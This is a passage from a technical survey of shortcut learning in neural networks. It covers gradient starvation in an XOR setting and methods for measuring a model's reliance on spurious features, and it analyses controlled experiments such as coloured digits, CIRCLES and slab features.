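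Phase II takes up most of training. The margins are now close to γ̄ on the majority group and −γ̄ on the minority group, where γ̄ is an average of w₃² over the neurons. Each step changes the shortcut weight by about

η·w₃·(1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^−γ̄)).

When the margin is large, the bracket is close to e^−γ̄ − λ. The first term is the majority group's remaining pull towards the shortcut, and the second is the minority group's pull away from it. Gradient starvation occurs here in a network whose hidden units change during training, because the growth of the core weights is now limited by a factor that also shrinks as e^−γ̄, apart from a very small additional term.

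The main theorem is that, with high probability, the accuracy at the end of phase II is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority group and at most d^−C on the minority group. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. This takes about log d/η steps for a very small initial scale and slightly fewer for a larger one. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on Glasgow's proof that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no shortcut.

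The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, because γ̄ reaches about log log d by the end of phase II, when e^−γ̄ is about 1/log d. If λ were larger than that, the minority group's pull would dominate and the shortcut weight would start to shrink. The theorem also places conditions on the learning rate, the number of neurons and the initial scale, and requires each batch to contain many more than d examples.

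This outcome is much worse than on the four-point data set with B = 1, where relying on the shortcut caused no errors. Under XOR, the core feature is equally reliable but takes much longer to learn, so the same early push towards the shortcut makes the network misclassify nearly every minority example.

### If the minority share stays constant

The theorem describes the network after a certain number of steps, not after unlimited training. Puli and colleagues similarly argue that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. In the XOR task with a constant λ, there is some evidence that the network does learn that feature later.

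If λ does not shrink as d grows, the shortcut weight stops growing when γ̄ reaches

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

As with the exponential loss on the four points, the shortcut's contribution settles at the value that would be best if there were no core feature. Minority examples still produce a gradient, and the core weights can keep growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with d = 100, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. For a large enough λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500. The neurons split into two separate sets, one using the core feature and the other the shortcut. In runs with 50 neurons and a large λ, the network eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly, but it kept some weight on the shortcut and so still relied on it.

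They also derive a formula for an idealised single neuron. It assumes that the output weight always has the same size as the shortcut weight, which is approximately true in phase II. If the shortcut weight starts at its equilibrium, √γ*, and the core weight is still too small to affect the margins, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the same remaining gradient as in the calculation of starvation above, and γ* is the square of the output weight. The core weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of

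log(√γ* / initial core weight) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. With an initial core weight of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Minority share λ | γ* | Growth rate | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

For small λ, reducing the minority share tenfold multiplies the time by roughly five to seven. These times exclude the earlier period in which the shortcut weight grows to equilibrium, which takes about another 12 units at λ = 0.1 if the weight starts at 0.01.

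The formula is a heuristic, not a theorem about the whole network. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive it by turning an upper bound on the growth of the core weights into an equation, dropping smaller terms and replacing many interacting neurons with one. The formula becomes inaccurate as λ approaches ½, as the row for λ = 0.4 shows. It predicts that the growth rate falls to zero, but a network with no useful shortcut learns XOR without difficulty. The prediction is wrong because the reduction ties the single neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut leaves that neuron too small to learn anything.

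The times are also unreliable predictions for a particular network. In the simulation that illustrates the three phases, λ was 0.1 and the core weights stayed small throughout phase II. The simulations support the claim that a large enough minority share allows the core feature to emerge, but not these exact times.

### Finite data and larger networks

Most practical training passes repeatedly over a fixed data set, which could change the result for constant λ. At the shortcut's equilibrium, minority examples supply half of the remaining gradient for the core feature, even if they make up only 1% of the data. If the network memorised them, that half would disappear. The minority examples would also no longer limit the shortcut weight, and as it grew, the majority group's half would shrink too. The core feature might then never catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that reusing data would require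 different proof techniques, so neither their theorem nor their reduction shows whether this happens.

The theorem and the simulations also cover different correlations. The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so it describes a sequence of tasks in which the minority group's share shrinks toward zero as d grows. It gives no threshold for a particular data set. At d = 1,000, for example, 1/log d is about 0.14, but the theorem does not determine whether a minority share of 0.05 or 0.01 is small enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that a proof for constant λ could track the distribution of neurons in an infinitely wide network, but they leave the problem open.

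The theorems for the rich regime and for XOR are also limited to networks with a single hidden layer, and both papers describe deeper networks as a difficult extension. Morwani and colleagues point out that theorists know where training leads for very wide one-hidden-layer networks but have no comparable understanding of deeper ones. The XOR proof assumes inputs of ±1 and exactly one core feature and one shortcut. In a photograph, the network may compute parts of the animal's shape and several properties of the background in the same layers, and any of these can affect how quickly it learns the others.

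## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

In a linear model of the four points, one weight shows how much the ground contributes to the score. An image network has no such weight, so researchers have to infer its reliance on the ground from how its outputs change when they alter the input.

### Reversing the correlation

A reversal test changes how often the shortcut agrees with the label and leaves everything else alone. The simulation by Puli and colleagues lowered it to 10%, and the digit experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues to 0%. If the agreement rate in the test set is q, accuracy is

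q · (majority accuracy) + (1 − q) · (minority accuracy).

The table compares four classifiers on the cow and camel task with B = 1:

| Classifier | 90% agreement | Minority group | 10% agreement | 10% agreement, shortcut 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ground | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Uses only the animal, misreads one in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Weights (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
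| Weights (1, 0.1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An ordinary test set, with the same 90% agreement as the training data, cannot distinguish the first two classifiers. Reversing the shortcut separates them by 80 points, but it does not separate the last two, because it detects reliance only when the shortcut changes the predicted label.

Reversal also needs a baseline, since a model may get minority examples wrong for other reasons. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, includes one. Its first screen takes examples that contain a cue but don't have the cue's usual label, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway. A significance test compares this rate with the rate on examples without the cue. Because the screen uses the training data, it would miss reliance on the cue in a model that had memorised every training example, since that model would make no errors.

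### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure that reversal hides by averaging across groups. If a model gets every camel on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, it scores 50% on minority examples split evenly between the two, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that some groups may be missing from the training data. Nobody can measure accuracy on a group that is missing from the test data, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) takes the minimum only over groups that have test examples. It also reports accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, to check that gains on the minority do not lower accuracy on the majority.

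Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues used their own loss to train a network on a version of CelebA with equal group sizes, so gender no longer predicted hair colour. The network's worst-group accuracy was still only 89%, but many of the images it got wrong had incorrect labels, including blond people labelled as not blond.

Sampling error also biases the minimum group accuracy downward. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on all four groups and each group has 100 test examples. The standard error for each group is 3 points, and the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 87%.

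### Shuffling one feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures reliance on a feature by replacing it with a random draw. For cows and camels, each picture keeps its animal and label but takes its ground from another picture chosen at random. Each kind of ground is then as common as before, but it no longer predicts the label.

They compare three quantities before and after shuffling:

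- Randomised accuracy is the accuracy on the shuffled data.
- Randomised AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It measures how well the scores rank one class above the other, and 0.5 is chance if the classes are equally common.
- The distribution of logits, the model's raw scores, shows changes that are too small to alter a label.

A model relies exclusively on one feature if shuffling that feature reduces accuracy and AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all the others leaves accuracy, AUC and logits unchanged.

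Accuracy alone can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. With weights (1, 0.1) on the animal and the ground, shuffling the ground leaves accuracy at 100%, and shuffling the animal reduces it to 50%. Weights (1, 0) give the same accuracies. But shuffling the animal gives an AUC of about 0.7 with weights (1, 0.1) and 0.5 with weights (1, 0). The small weight on the ground breaks ties between examples with the same core value, and it breaks most of them correctly because the ground still agrees with the original label 90% of the time. The AUC does not show the size of that weight, since any positive shortcut weight smaller than the core weight produces the same ranking.

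Redundant features can hide a model's reliance on each of them. If a model takes a majority vote among three fully predictive features, shuffling any one of them leaves every prediction correct, although the model uses all three.

Shuffling also requires features that researchers can separate. Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other, so they could swap either half between images. In an ordinary photograph, moving an animal to a new background may leave visible edges or mismatched lighting, which can themselves cause errors.

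### Enlarging the shortcut

Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) assign different labels only if the shortcut is more than ten times its training size. When the shortcut has size s, the second classifier's margin on minority examples is 1 − 0.1s, which is negative only when s exceeds 10.

Nagarajan and colleagues varied the size of the shortcut as well as its correlation with the label. In one test, they gave each digit image a second channel whose pixels were either all off or all at one fixed brightness. They trained the model at a single brightness and measured its accuracy on the majority and minority groups at many others.

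Enlarging the shortcut at test time can detect reliance that reversal misses, but the errors are harder to interpret because they can occur without any learned correlation between shortcut and label. In another experiment, the researchers added a line to one colour channel of every training photograph, whatever its class, so the line did not predict the label. When they made the line brighter at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell by 27% or more. When they erased the photograph from that channel, leaving only the line, brightening it did not reduce accuracy. The network had learned to use that channel to recognise the object, and the brighter line interfered with that signal, as in the earlier task where core and shortcut share a coordinate.

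Passing such a test does not rule out reliance on a shortcut either. The brighter line made the network fail, but random Gaussian changes did not, because they did not line up with the weights the network had learned.

### Comparing weights

For a linear model, researchers can compare the weights directly if they account for scale. On separable data the weights keep growing during training, so Nagarajan and colleagues track w_short/√(w_core² + w_short²) instead of w_short alone. The shortcut's contribution also depends on its size, B. A shortcut weight of 0.1 contributes a tenth as much as a core weight of 1 when B = 1, but just as much when B = 10.

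A model can give a shortcut positive weight without making errors. For example, Puli and colleagues report 100% test accuracy for a model trained on 1,000 examples from their data model, with 200 coordinates instead of 300.

The result depends on the noise weights too. In this data model, accuracy on new minority examples is

Φ((w_core − B·w_short) / ‖w_noise‖),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Accuracy is above 50% whenever w_core exceeds B·w_short, but it approaches 100% only if the difference is several times the length of the noise weights. With w_core = 1 and B·w_short = 0.5, accuracy is 84% if the noise weights have length 0.5 and almost 100% if they have length 0.1.

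### Probing the network's activations

If a probe can predict the ground from a network's internal activations, those activations contain information about the ground. A low score is less informative because the probe may be too simple to extract information that is there, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies a more serious limitation. Researchers train the probe separately from the original network, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between available information and causal use as well established.

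*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated the problem using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained some models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Chance was 50%. Much of the information came from word representations learned beforehand, since the probe's accuracy fell to about 60% when the model started from random ones instead.

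Finding the ground or the animal in a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network relies on that feature. If the ground matches the animal in 90% of the probe's data, a probe for the animal can also score 90% by reading only the ground, so its training and test data should contain equal numbers of each combination of animal and ground.

Belinkov describes two useful baselines. One is a probe trained on a randomised version of the network, and the other is a probe trained to predict random labels, which it can do only by memorising. He also cites a study in which properties that were easier to extract had more influence on the model's predictions. Probing results can be a clue to whether the model uses a property, but testing this directly requires changing the activations and observing the output.

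### Controls for a causal claim

To attribute a failure to the correlation between shortcut and label, researchers need to train the same model on data without that correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues did this in their duplication experiment on statistical skew. Their control set held two copies of each digit image, one where the shortcut agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. For the skewed set, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by 10 to 1.

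In a similar experiment on photographs, even the network trained without the correlation lost some accuracy when the shortcut changed. The effect of the correlation is therefore only the difference between the two networks' drops in accuracy. The networks also need the same number of training steps. The digit sets had 60,000 and 330,000 examples, so the same number of passes at the same batch size would give the second network 5.5 times as many steps.

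Researchers also need to check that the network can learn the core feature alone from the available data, because otherwise a failure to learn the task can look like reliance on a shortcut. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that weak classifiers of dog breeds often made mistakes because they had underfitted or confused similar breeds. Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from their synthetic data and found that the same networks, with the same number of examples, reached 100% accuracy on the complex features. For their combined images, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not quite fully predictive for that network.

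Results can vary considerably between random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Nagarajan and colleagues average at least five runs, while Puli and colleagues use two. In Puli and colleagues' results for ERM on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the two runs were at least 13 points apart.

More seeds do not make up for a small minority group in the test set, because every run uses the same few examples. With 56 test images and a measured accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction.

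### Not learned, little used or memorised

A network that misclassifies cows on sand may never have learned to recognise a cow's shape. Or it may have learned the shape but given it too little weight to overcome the ground. A network can also use the shape to some extent but fit the few training cows on sand by memorising details of those particular pictures. Measurements on the minority group help to separate these cases:

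| Finding | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Probe for the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core not learned | Low | Low | No better than on an untrained network |
| Core learned, given little weight | Low | Low | High |
| Minority examples memorised | High | Low | High if the core was learned |

Another way to tell the first two cases apart is to retrain only the network's last layer on data without the correlation. If minority accuracy recovers, the core feature was already in the activations. In a pretrained network, though, it may have been there before training on the task began.

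*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation as predicting minority examples accurately in training but not in testing. Its Waterbirds results fit this definition only partly. Accuracy on landbirds over water was 47.8% in training and 35.7% in testing, so most of the errors already occurred in training. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained is a clearer case because it made no training errors.

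To look for memorisation directly, You and colleagues switched off up to three channels of their network with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points on the minority groups but by no more than 2.2 on the majority groups, while minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable. The stable test accuracy supports memorisation. The contrast between groups is weaker evidence, because a group with accuracy near 50% may have many examples close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the prediction. *FairDropout* (2025) adds evidence of memorisation by showing that removing the neurons most critical to individual minority training examples improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

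A gap between training and test accuracy does not prove memorisation. The max-margin classifier in the earlier B = 2 example labels every minority animal in training correctly but only 90% of new ones. It has only two weights, both on real features, so it cannot have memorised individual pictures.

Low core weight and memorisation can also occur together, as they did in the 300-coordinate simulation by Puli and colleagues. The model's test accuracy was about 30% on the minority group and 90% on the majority group. Using the formula for minority accuracy, and the same formula with a plus sign in place of the minus for majority accuracy, we can infer that the shortcut contributed about 2.4 times as much to the score as the core did, and that the noise weights added a random amount with a standard deviation about 2.6 times the core's contribution. The model had learned the core feature but gave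 it too little weight to overcome the shortcut, and it fitted the minority training examples largely through their noise.

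## Controlled experiments with an easy core feature

In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues tested their theory on small data sets to which they had added the shortcut themselves. Their models were modest even for the time: a linear classifier on random features, a three-layer network for digits and a 20-layer ResNet for photographs. They report most results as curves, and for several of the accuracy losses they give only a lower limit.

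### Digits and a single extra number

In the digit experiment, the researchers multiplied the 784 pixels of each image by a random Gaussian matrix and set negative results to zero, which gave 50,000 core features. The shortcut was one more number, +100 or −100. Its size was about a tenth of the length of the whole core vector, but more than 20 times that of a typical core feature, which was about 4.5. A classifier that minimises its weights can therefore use the shortcut with only a small weight.

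The max-margin classifier's accuracy on digits fell steadily as the training correlation rose, and a version of the experiment with the first two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, gave a similar result. The researchers used only two classes because random features did poorly on the full set even without a change in the shortcut.

They then tested the premise of their theorem on geometric skew, that larger samples need larger weights. They fitted max-margin classifiers to samples of increasing size, using only the core features, and the norm of the weights grew with sample size on both data sets. The full theorem uses the norm of a classifier that must also put the examples outside the sample on the correct side of the boundary, and adding this requirement hardly changed the norm.

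Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that this growth occurs because larger samples contain harder examples. Memorising individual images may also contribute. Their training sets had at most 6,400 images, and that many points in 50,000 dimensions are almost always linearly separable, whatever their labels. For the same reason, separability in the sample does not prove that a linear rule on these features would classify every digit correctly.

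Neural networks have no equally clear margin, so the researchers measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with sample size for the digit network. For the ResNet, it grew under SGD with a fixed learning rate but levelled off under Adam with a decaying one, which the researchers attribute to the decay. Some of the SGD runs stopped at 99% training accuracy, so some of the distances come from networks that didn't fit the training data perfectly.

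### Coloured lines

The CIFAR-10 experiment extends the cow and camel task to ten classes. The researchers drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first. Each of the four lines could be bright or dark, which allows 16 patterns. They assigned one pattern to each class. Half of the training images carried the pattern of their own class, and the rest carried a pattern chosen at random from the other nine classes.

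A model that used only the lines would be right 50% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Although the objects were visible except where the lines covered them, the ResNet lost roughly 10 percentage points of accuracy or more when the correlation changed.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the loss to geometric skew, because the ResNet's weights had to move further to fit more images. The experiment cannot establish this, since the data also had a statistical skew. Each class's own pattern was nine times as common in that class as any other pattern.

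### Cats and dogs in two colours

A network can also fail on a colour that is uncorrelated with the label. In this experiment, the researchers copied one channel of each cat or dog photograph into the green and blue channels. Bluish images had 95% of the brightness in blue and 5% in green, and greenish images had the reverse. The researchers chose each image's colour at random, regardless of the animal.

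When about 18 of the 18,000 training images (0.1%) showed greenish animals, the network's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points on a test set made up entirely of greenish images. The drop was smaller when greenish images made up 10% of the training set.

The proposed explanation is a correlation that nobody would notice by looking at the pictures. Let I be the original one-channel image. Then

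blue + green = I for every image,

blue − green = 0.9·I for bluish images and −0.9·I for greenish ones.

(The paper gives the second factor as twice as large, which does not match its formula for the colours.) If some weights w separate cats from dogs in I, the score w·(blue − green) classifies bluish images correctly and greenish images incorrectly. The score is therefore a shortcut that agrees with the label on 99.9% of the training set, and the greenish images are its minority group.

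Nagarajan and colleagues call this argument informal, and in a linear model it is incomplete. A max-margin classifier without an intercept, trained only on bluish images, would have weights proportional to 0.95·w on blue and 0.05·w on green. Its score would be 0.905·(w·I) on a bluish image and 0.095·(w·I) on a greenish one. The second score is about 90% smaller but has the same sign, so there would be no new errors. An intercept could cause errors by outweighing these small scores and putting most greenish images in the same class. A nonlinear network could fail in other ways, for instance by classifying the animal mainly from the blue channel, which is 19 times dimmer in greenish images.

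A related experiment on digits has better controls. During training, the researchers split each digit between two channels, always making the first brighter. For testing, they moved the digit entirely to the second. Networks trained on this unequal split lost more accuracy than control networks trained on digits that were split evenly or that alternated which channel was brighter. The consistent imbalance was therefore at least part of the cause.

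### A line in the third channel

The brighter line did not predict the label either. It lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27 points, but only when the same channel also contained the photograph. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the researchers added 4 to every pixel of the third channel and divided the result by 9. The photograph in that channel kept only a ninth of its original contrast, but the network still gave the channel enough weight for the line to disrupt its predictions.

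Training on more varied lines made the network more robust to brighter ones, even though neither kind of line predicted the class. In the varied training set, half of the images had a horizontal line instead of a vertical one.

Another digit task tested the effect of many weak shortcuts. Each pixel of a second channel independently matched the label 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. At test time no pixel matched, and accuracy fell to zero. Together, the pixels almost fully predicted the label in training. A majority vote of all 784 would be right about 99.7% of the time even at the 55% rate. But the test was much harsher than a simple reversal of the training correlation, because the sum of the pixels favored the wrong label five to ten times as strongly as it had favored the right one on average in training.

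### Duplicating the majority group

In most of these tasks the two skews occur together. The duplication experiment separates them because its minority group contains exactly the same core features as its majority group. Both groups then need equally large weights, so there is no geometric skew. Copying majority examples adds no new constraint to the max-margin problem, so it changes only the statistical skew.

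For digits, the researchers started with 30,000 distinct images. The network trained at a ratio of 10 to 1 lost more accuracy than the control network when the researchers changed the shortcut's brightness and its agreement with the label. This held for both faint and bright shortcuts.

The CIFAR-10 version used the coloured lines. Each photograph appeared ten times, once with each pattern, and the researchers then added 81 more copies of every image whose pattern matched its class. They report a ratio of 10 to 1, but these counts give 82 matching copies to 9 non-matching ones, or about 9.1 to 1. The network trained on this set again relied more on the lines.

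The larger set had 455,000 images but only 5,000 distinct photographs, a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 training set, so the ResNet recognised objects poorly even without a misleading line. Such a line changes a network's prediction more easily when the network has weak evidence about the object, so the same skew might matter less with 50,000 distinct photographs.

### Circles in two dimensions

A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) built a data set called CIRCLES, whose examples are points in the plane. The horizontal position gives the label and the vertical position is the shortcut. The points form four round clusters of radius 2, centred at ±2.5 in each direction, so a vertical line through the middle separates the classes with a gap of 0.5 on either side.

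The shortcut always agreed with the label in a share β of the training data and was independent of the label in the rest. Small ReLU networks trained by ERM showed no substantial loss of accuracy until β reached about 0.99. At that point, the minority group, where the shortcut disagreed with the label, was about 0.5% of the training set, because the shortcut agreed by chance in half of the independent data.

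They also stretched the circles into ellipses at β = 0.99. The loss stayed below 1% and appeared only when the vertical radius was at least as large as the horizontal one. When they drew the correlated and independent examples in separate batches, which gives the rare examples more influence, the loss disappeared. They concluded that networks trained by SGD are robust on easy tasks, "unlike maximum margin solutions".

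### What could reconcile the results

No experiment has changed the digit task into CIRCLES one property at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference. The difference need not come from SGD, because a max-margin classifier would also do well on CIRCLES.

Suppose the majority clusters are completely filled, but training includes only one minority example per class, at the centre of its cluster. The core-only classifier needs a weight of 2 because the hardest majority examples have a core value of 0.5. The max-margin classifier has weights of about 0.71 on the core and 0.31 on the shortcut. It relies heavily on the shortcut, but it would mislabel only about 4% of new minority examples, because few points lie near the inner edge of a cluster. In Sreekumar and Boddeti's test, where half of the examples agree with the shortcut, accuracy would fall by about 2 points.

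That test is gentler than a complete reversal, and it can miss reliance on the vertical position that causes no errors.

The number of dimensions probably matters too. CIRCLES has no extra coordinates with which a network could memorise minority examples, whereas the digit task has tens of thousands. But low dimension alone does not prevent failure, as Nagarajan and colleagues found on a table of health data with 20 features per person. The task was to classify people by level of obesity, and the shortcut was whether they used public transport. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data was right on every test example and gave the shortcut almost no weight. The researchers then selected a training set in which the shortcut agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10:

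| | Digits | Obesity | CIRCLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features besides the shortcut | 50,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Classifier | Linear, max-margin | Linear, max-margin | ReLU network |
| Smallest minority share with a reported result | 0% | 1.7% | About 0.5% |
| Shortcut in the test | Always disagrees | Always disagrees | Independent of the label |
| Result | Accuracy falls steadily as agreement rises | 57.2% on the minority, 99.5% on the majority | Little loss until β is about 0.99 |

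In the obesity task, the shortcut's weight was only 12% of the length of the weight vector. It still caused so many errors because the other features did not outweigh it for 42.8% of the minority test examples. In CIRCLES, most examples lie far from the boundary. The density of data near the boundary may therefore matter more than the number of dimensions.

Sample size could also explain part of the difference. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* studies an easy two-feature task in which the core feature's true margin is 0.1. As the sample grew, the smallest core margin in the minority group fell to 0.1 and stayed there. Once both groups include examples that close to the boundary, geometric skew disappears and only statistical skew remains. The same should happen in CIRCLES, where the limit is 0.5, but Sreekumar and Boddeti do not give their sample size.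 The digit task was much further from its limit, since its norm was still rising over samples of hundreds or thousands of images.

Statistical skew would not necessarily cause errors in CIRCLES either. Its core and shortcut features have the same scale, as in the four-point data set with B = 1, where gradient descent gave the shortcut some weight but classified every minority example correctly.

### Later experiments

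The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses altered versions of the task. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the agreement between colour and label from 50% to 98% and then reverses it. ERM's accuracy on the reversed data fell to 14%. But a model that used only shape scored about 85%, so shape, the core feature, was not fully predictive, and colour carried useful extra information.

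*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that ERM's worst-group accuracy on coloured digits rose from 0.60 to 0.76 with more data. This fits the suggestion that sample size matters, but the gain could come from better coverage of the minority group or from better recognition of digits in general. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* uses the term "easy-to-learn" but assumes that the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut, so it tests a different cause of shortcut learning.

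The clearest contrast with CIRCLES is WINDMILL, another set of points in the plane, which the same researchers used in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025). The core feature again fully predicts the label, but its boundary follows the curved blades of a windmill, while the shortcut is the distance from the centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40,000 examples, with the shortcut independent of the label in 1% of them.

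Accuracy was 99.97% on data with the correlation and 58.56% on data without it. Since the shortcut still agrees with the label in half of the second set, the network must have been right on only about 17% of the minority group, where the two disagree. The same 1% of independent data had been nearly enough in CIRCLES, where a straight line could separate the classes using the core feature.

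## Controlled experiments with a simpler or more prominent shortcut

The contrast between CIRCLES and WINDMILL suggests that a model can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is fully predictive, if using the core feature requires a more complex function. Several experiments test this by controlling the complexity of each feature. Others make the shortcut larger or more prominent.

### Lines and slabs

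Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes as well as possible with that feature alone. Their simplest feature is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab feature, the classes alternate over k intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A 3-slab feature, for example, is near zero for one class and far from zero, in either direction, for the other.

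Their main synthetic data set has 50 features: one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which determines the label by itself. Networks trained on 50,000 examples used only the linear feature. Shuffling the linear feature between examples lowered the AUC from 1.0 to about 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slabs at once left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores.

In the images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, a zero always accompanies a car and a one always accompanies a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. The result held up under most of the changes that the researchers tried:

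| What they varied | Range | AUC after shuffling the simplest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Network, synthetic data | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent, with one or two layers | 0.49–0.51 |
| Network, image data | Four standard image networks, three choices of classes | 0.50–0.54 |
| Optimiser and activation function | SGD, Adam and RMSProp, with four activation functions | 0.495–0.502 |
| Regularisation | Dropout of up to 10%, two strengths of weight penalty | 0.50 |
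| Scale of the random starting weights | 0.1 to 10 times the usual scale | 0.49–0.51 |

Even with 249 slabs and one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear feature. The researchers also trained a network on slabs alone, then replaced a slab it didn't use with a linear feature and continued training. This network began to use the linear feature but still relied somewhat on the slabs.

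In all of these tasks, both kinds of feature predict every training label correctly, so there is no minority group. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the data shows which rule the researchers intended. These experiments show which of several perfect rules a model learns, but not whether it would keep a simple rule that some training examples contradict.

### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first input equals y. The second input is a 3-slab feature: it is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y = +1. The remaining d − 2 inputs are Gaussian noise. The network has k hidden units and computes

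f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x).

Each vⱼ stays at its starting value of +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the weights wⱼ. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1.

According to the theorem, when d is large and there are at least on the order of d² training examples, a bounded number of gradient steps brings the test error close to zero. By then every hidden unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear input, and its weight on the slab is smaller by a factor of at least about √d.

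The slab is at the same disadvantage as the core feature in the XOR theorem. Every example that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's linear weight in the same direction, but the pushes on its slab weight nearly cancel because that weight starts out small.

The theorem covers only a short period of training. On any example about half of the hidden units are active, and at the final weights they produce a score of about

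(k/2) · (1/√k) · (2/√k) = 1,

the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero. The linear feature has then removed almost all of the loss, so there is little left to push the network towards the slab. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and the theorem does not cover it.

Shah and colleagues describe this outcome as simplicity "at the cost of margin", because a boundary that used both features could be further from the data. This description depends on their definition of margin as the distance from an input to the boundary. Morwani and colleagues instead measured the score relative to the size of the network's weights, and proved that on data like these the max-margin network uses only the linear feature, which is also the feature that simplicity bias favours.

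### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

In another experiment, closer to the cow and camel task, Shah and colleagues turned the linear feature into an imperfect shortcut by giving it a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 on 10% of the examples. Its sign is wrong on half of those, so it predicts the label 95% of the time. The other 49 features are complex core features, each a fully predictive 7-slab.

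Fully connected networks trained on 40,000 examples reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training set but only 94.0% to 94.9% on the test set. Shuffling the linear feature reduced test accuracy to about 50%. The networks had relied on this shortcut and memorised most of the training examples on which it failed. When the linear feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached about 100% test accuracy. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network and kept the best.

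The shortcut slows the learning of the slabs, but the slowdown seems too small to explain the result. For a two-valued shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the factor 4p(1 − p) from *Complexity Matters* is 0.19. Here the factor is about 0.1, because once a network has fitted the linear feature, only the noisy tenth of the examples still produces much gradient. Learning the slabs would take roughly ten times as long, and the researchers allowed up to 10 million steps. Memorisation is a more likely cause, since it removes the remaining gradient too. It also lowers the loss, which could have ended training before the network learned the slabs, because training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01.

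Preventing memorisation was not enough to make the networks learn the slabs. With weight decay above 0.0005, accuracy stayed at 95% on both training and test data even after 10 million steps. Weight decay that strong may also have kept the weights too small to represent six cuts, so this result doesn't show what a network would do if it could learn the slabs but not memorise.

### When the simple feature leaves the answer open

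Networks do use a complex feature when the simple one only partly determines the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with photographs from four classes (car, cat, dog and truck). In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the digit 2 only with dogs and trucks. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two classes, while the photograph was enough to determine it.

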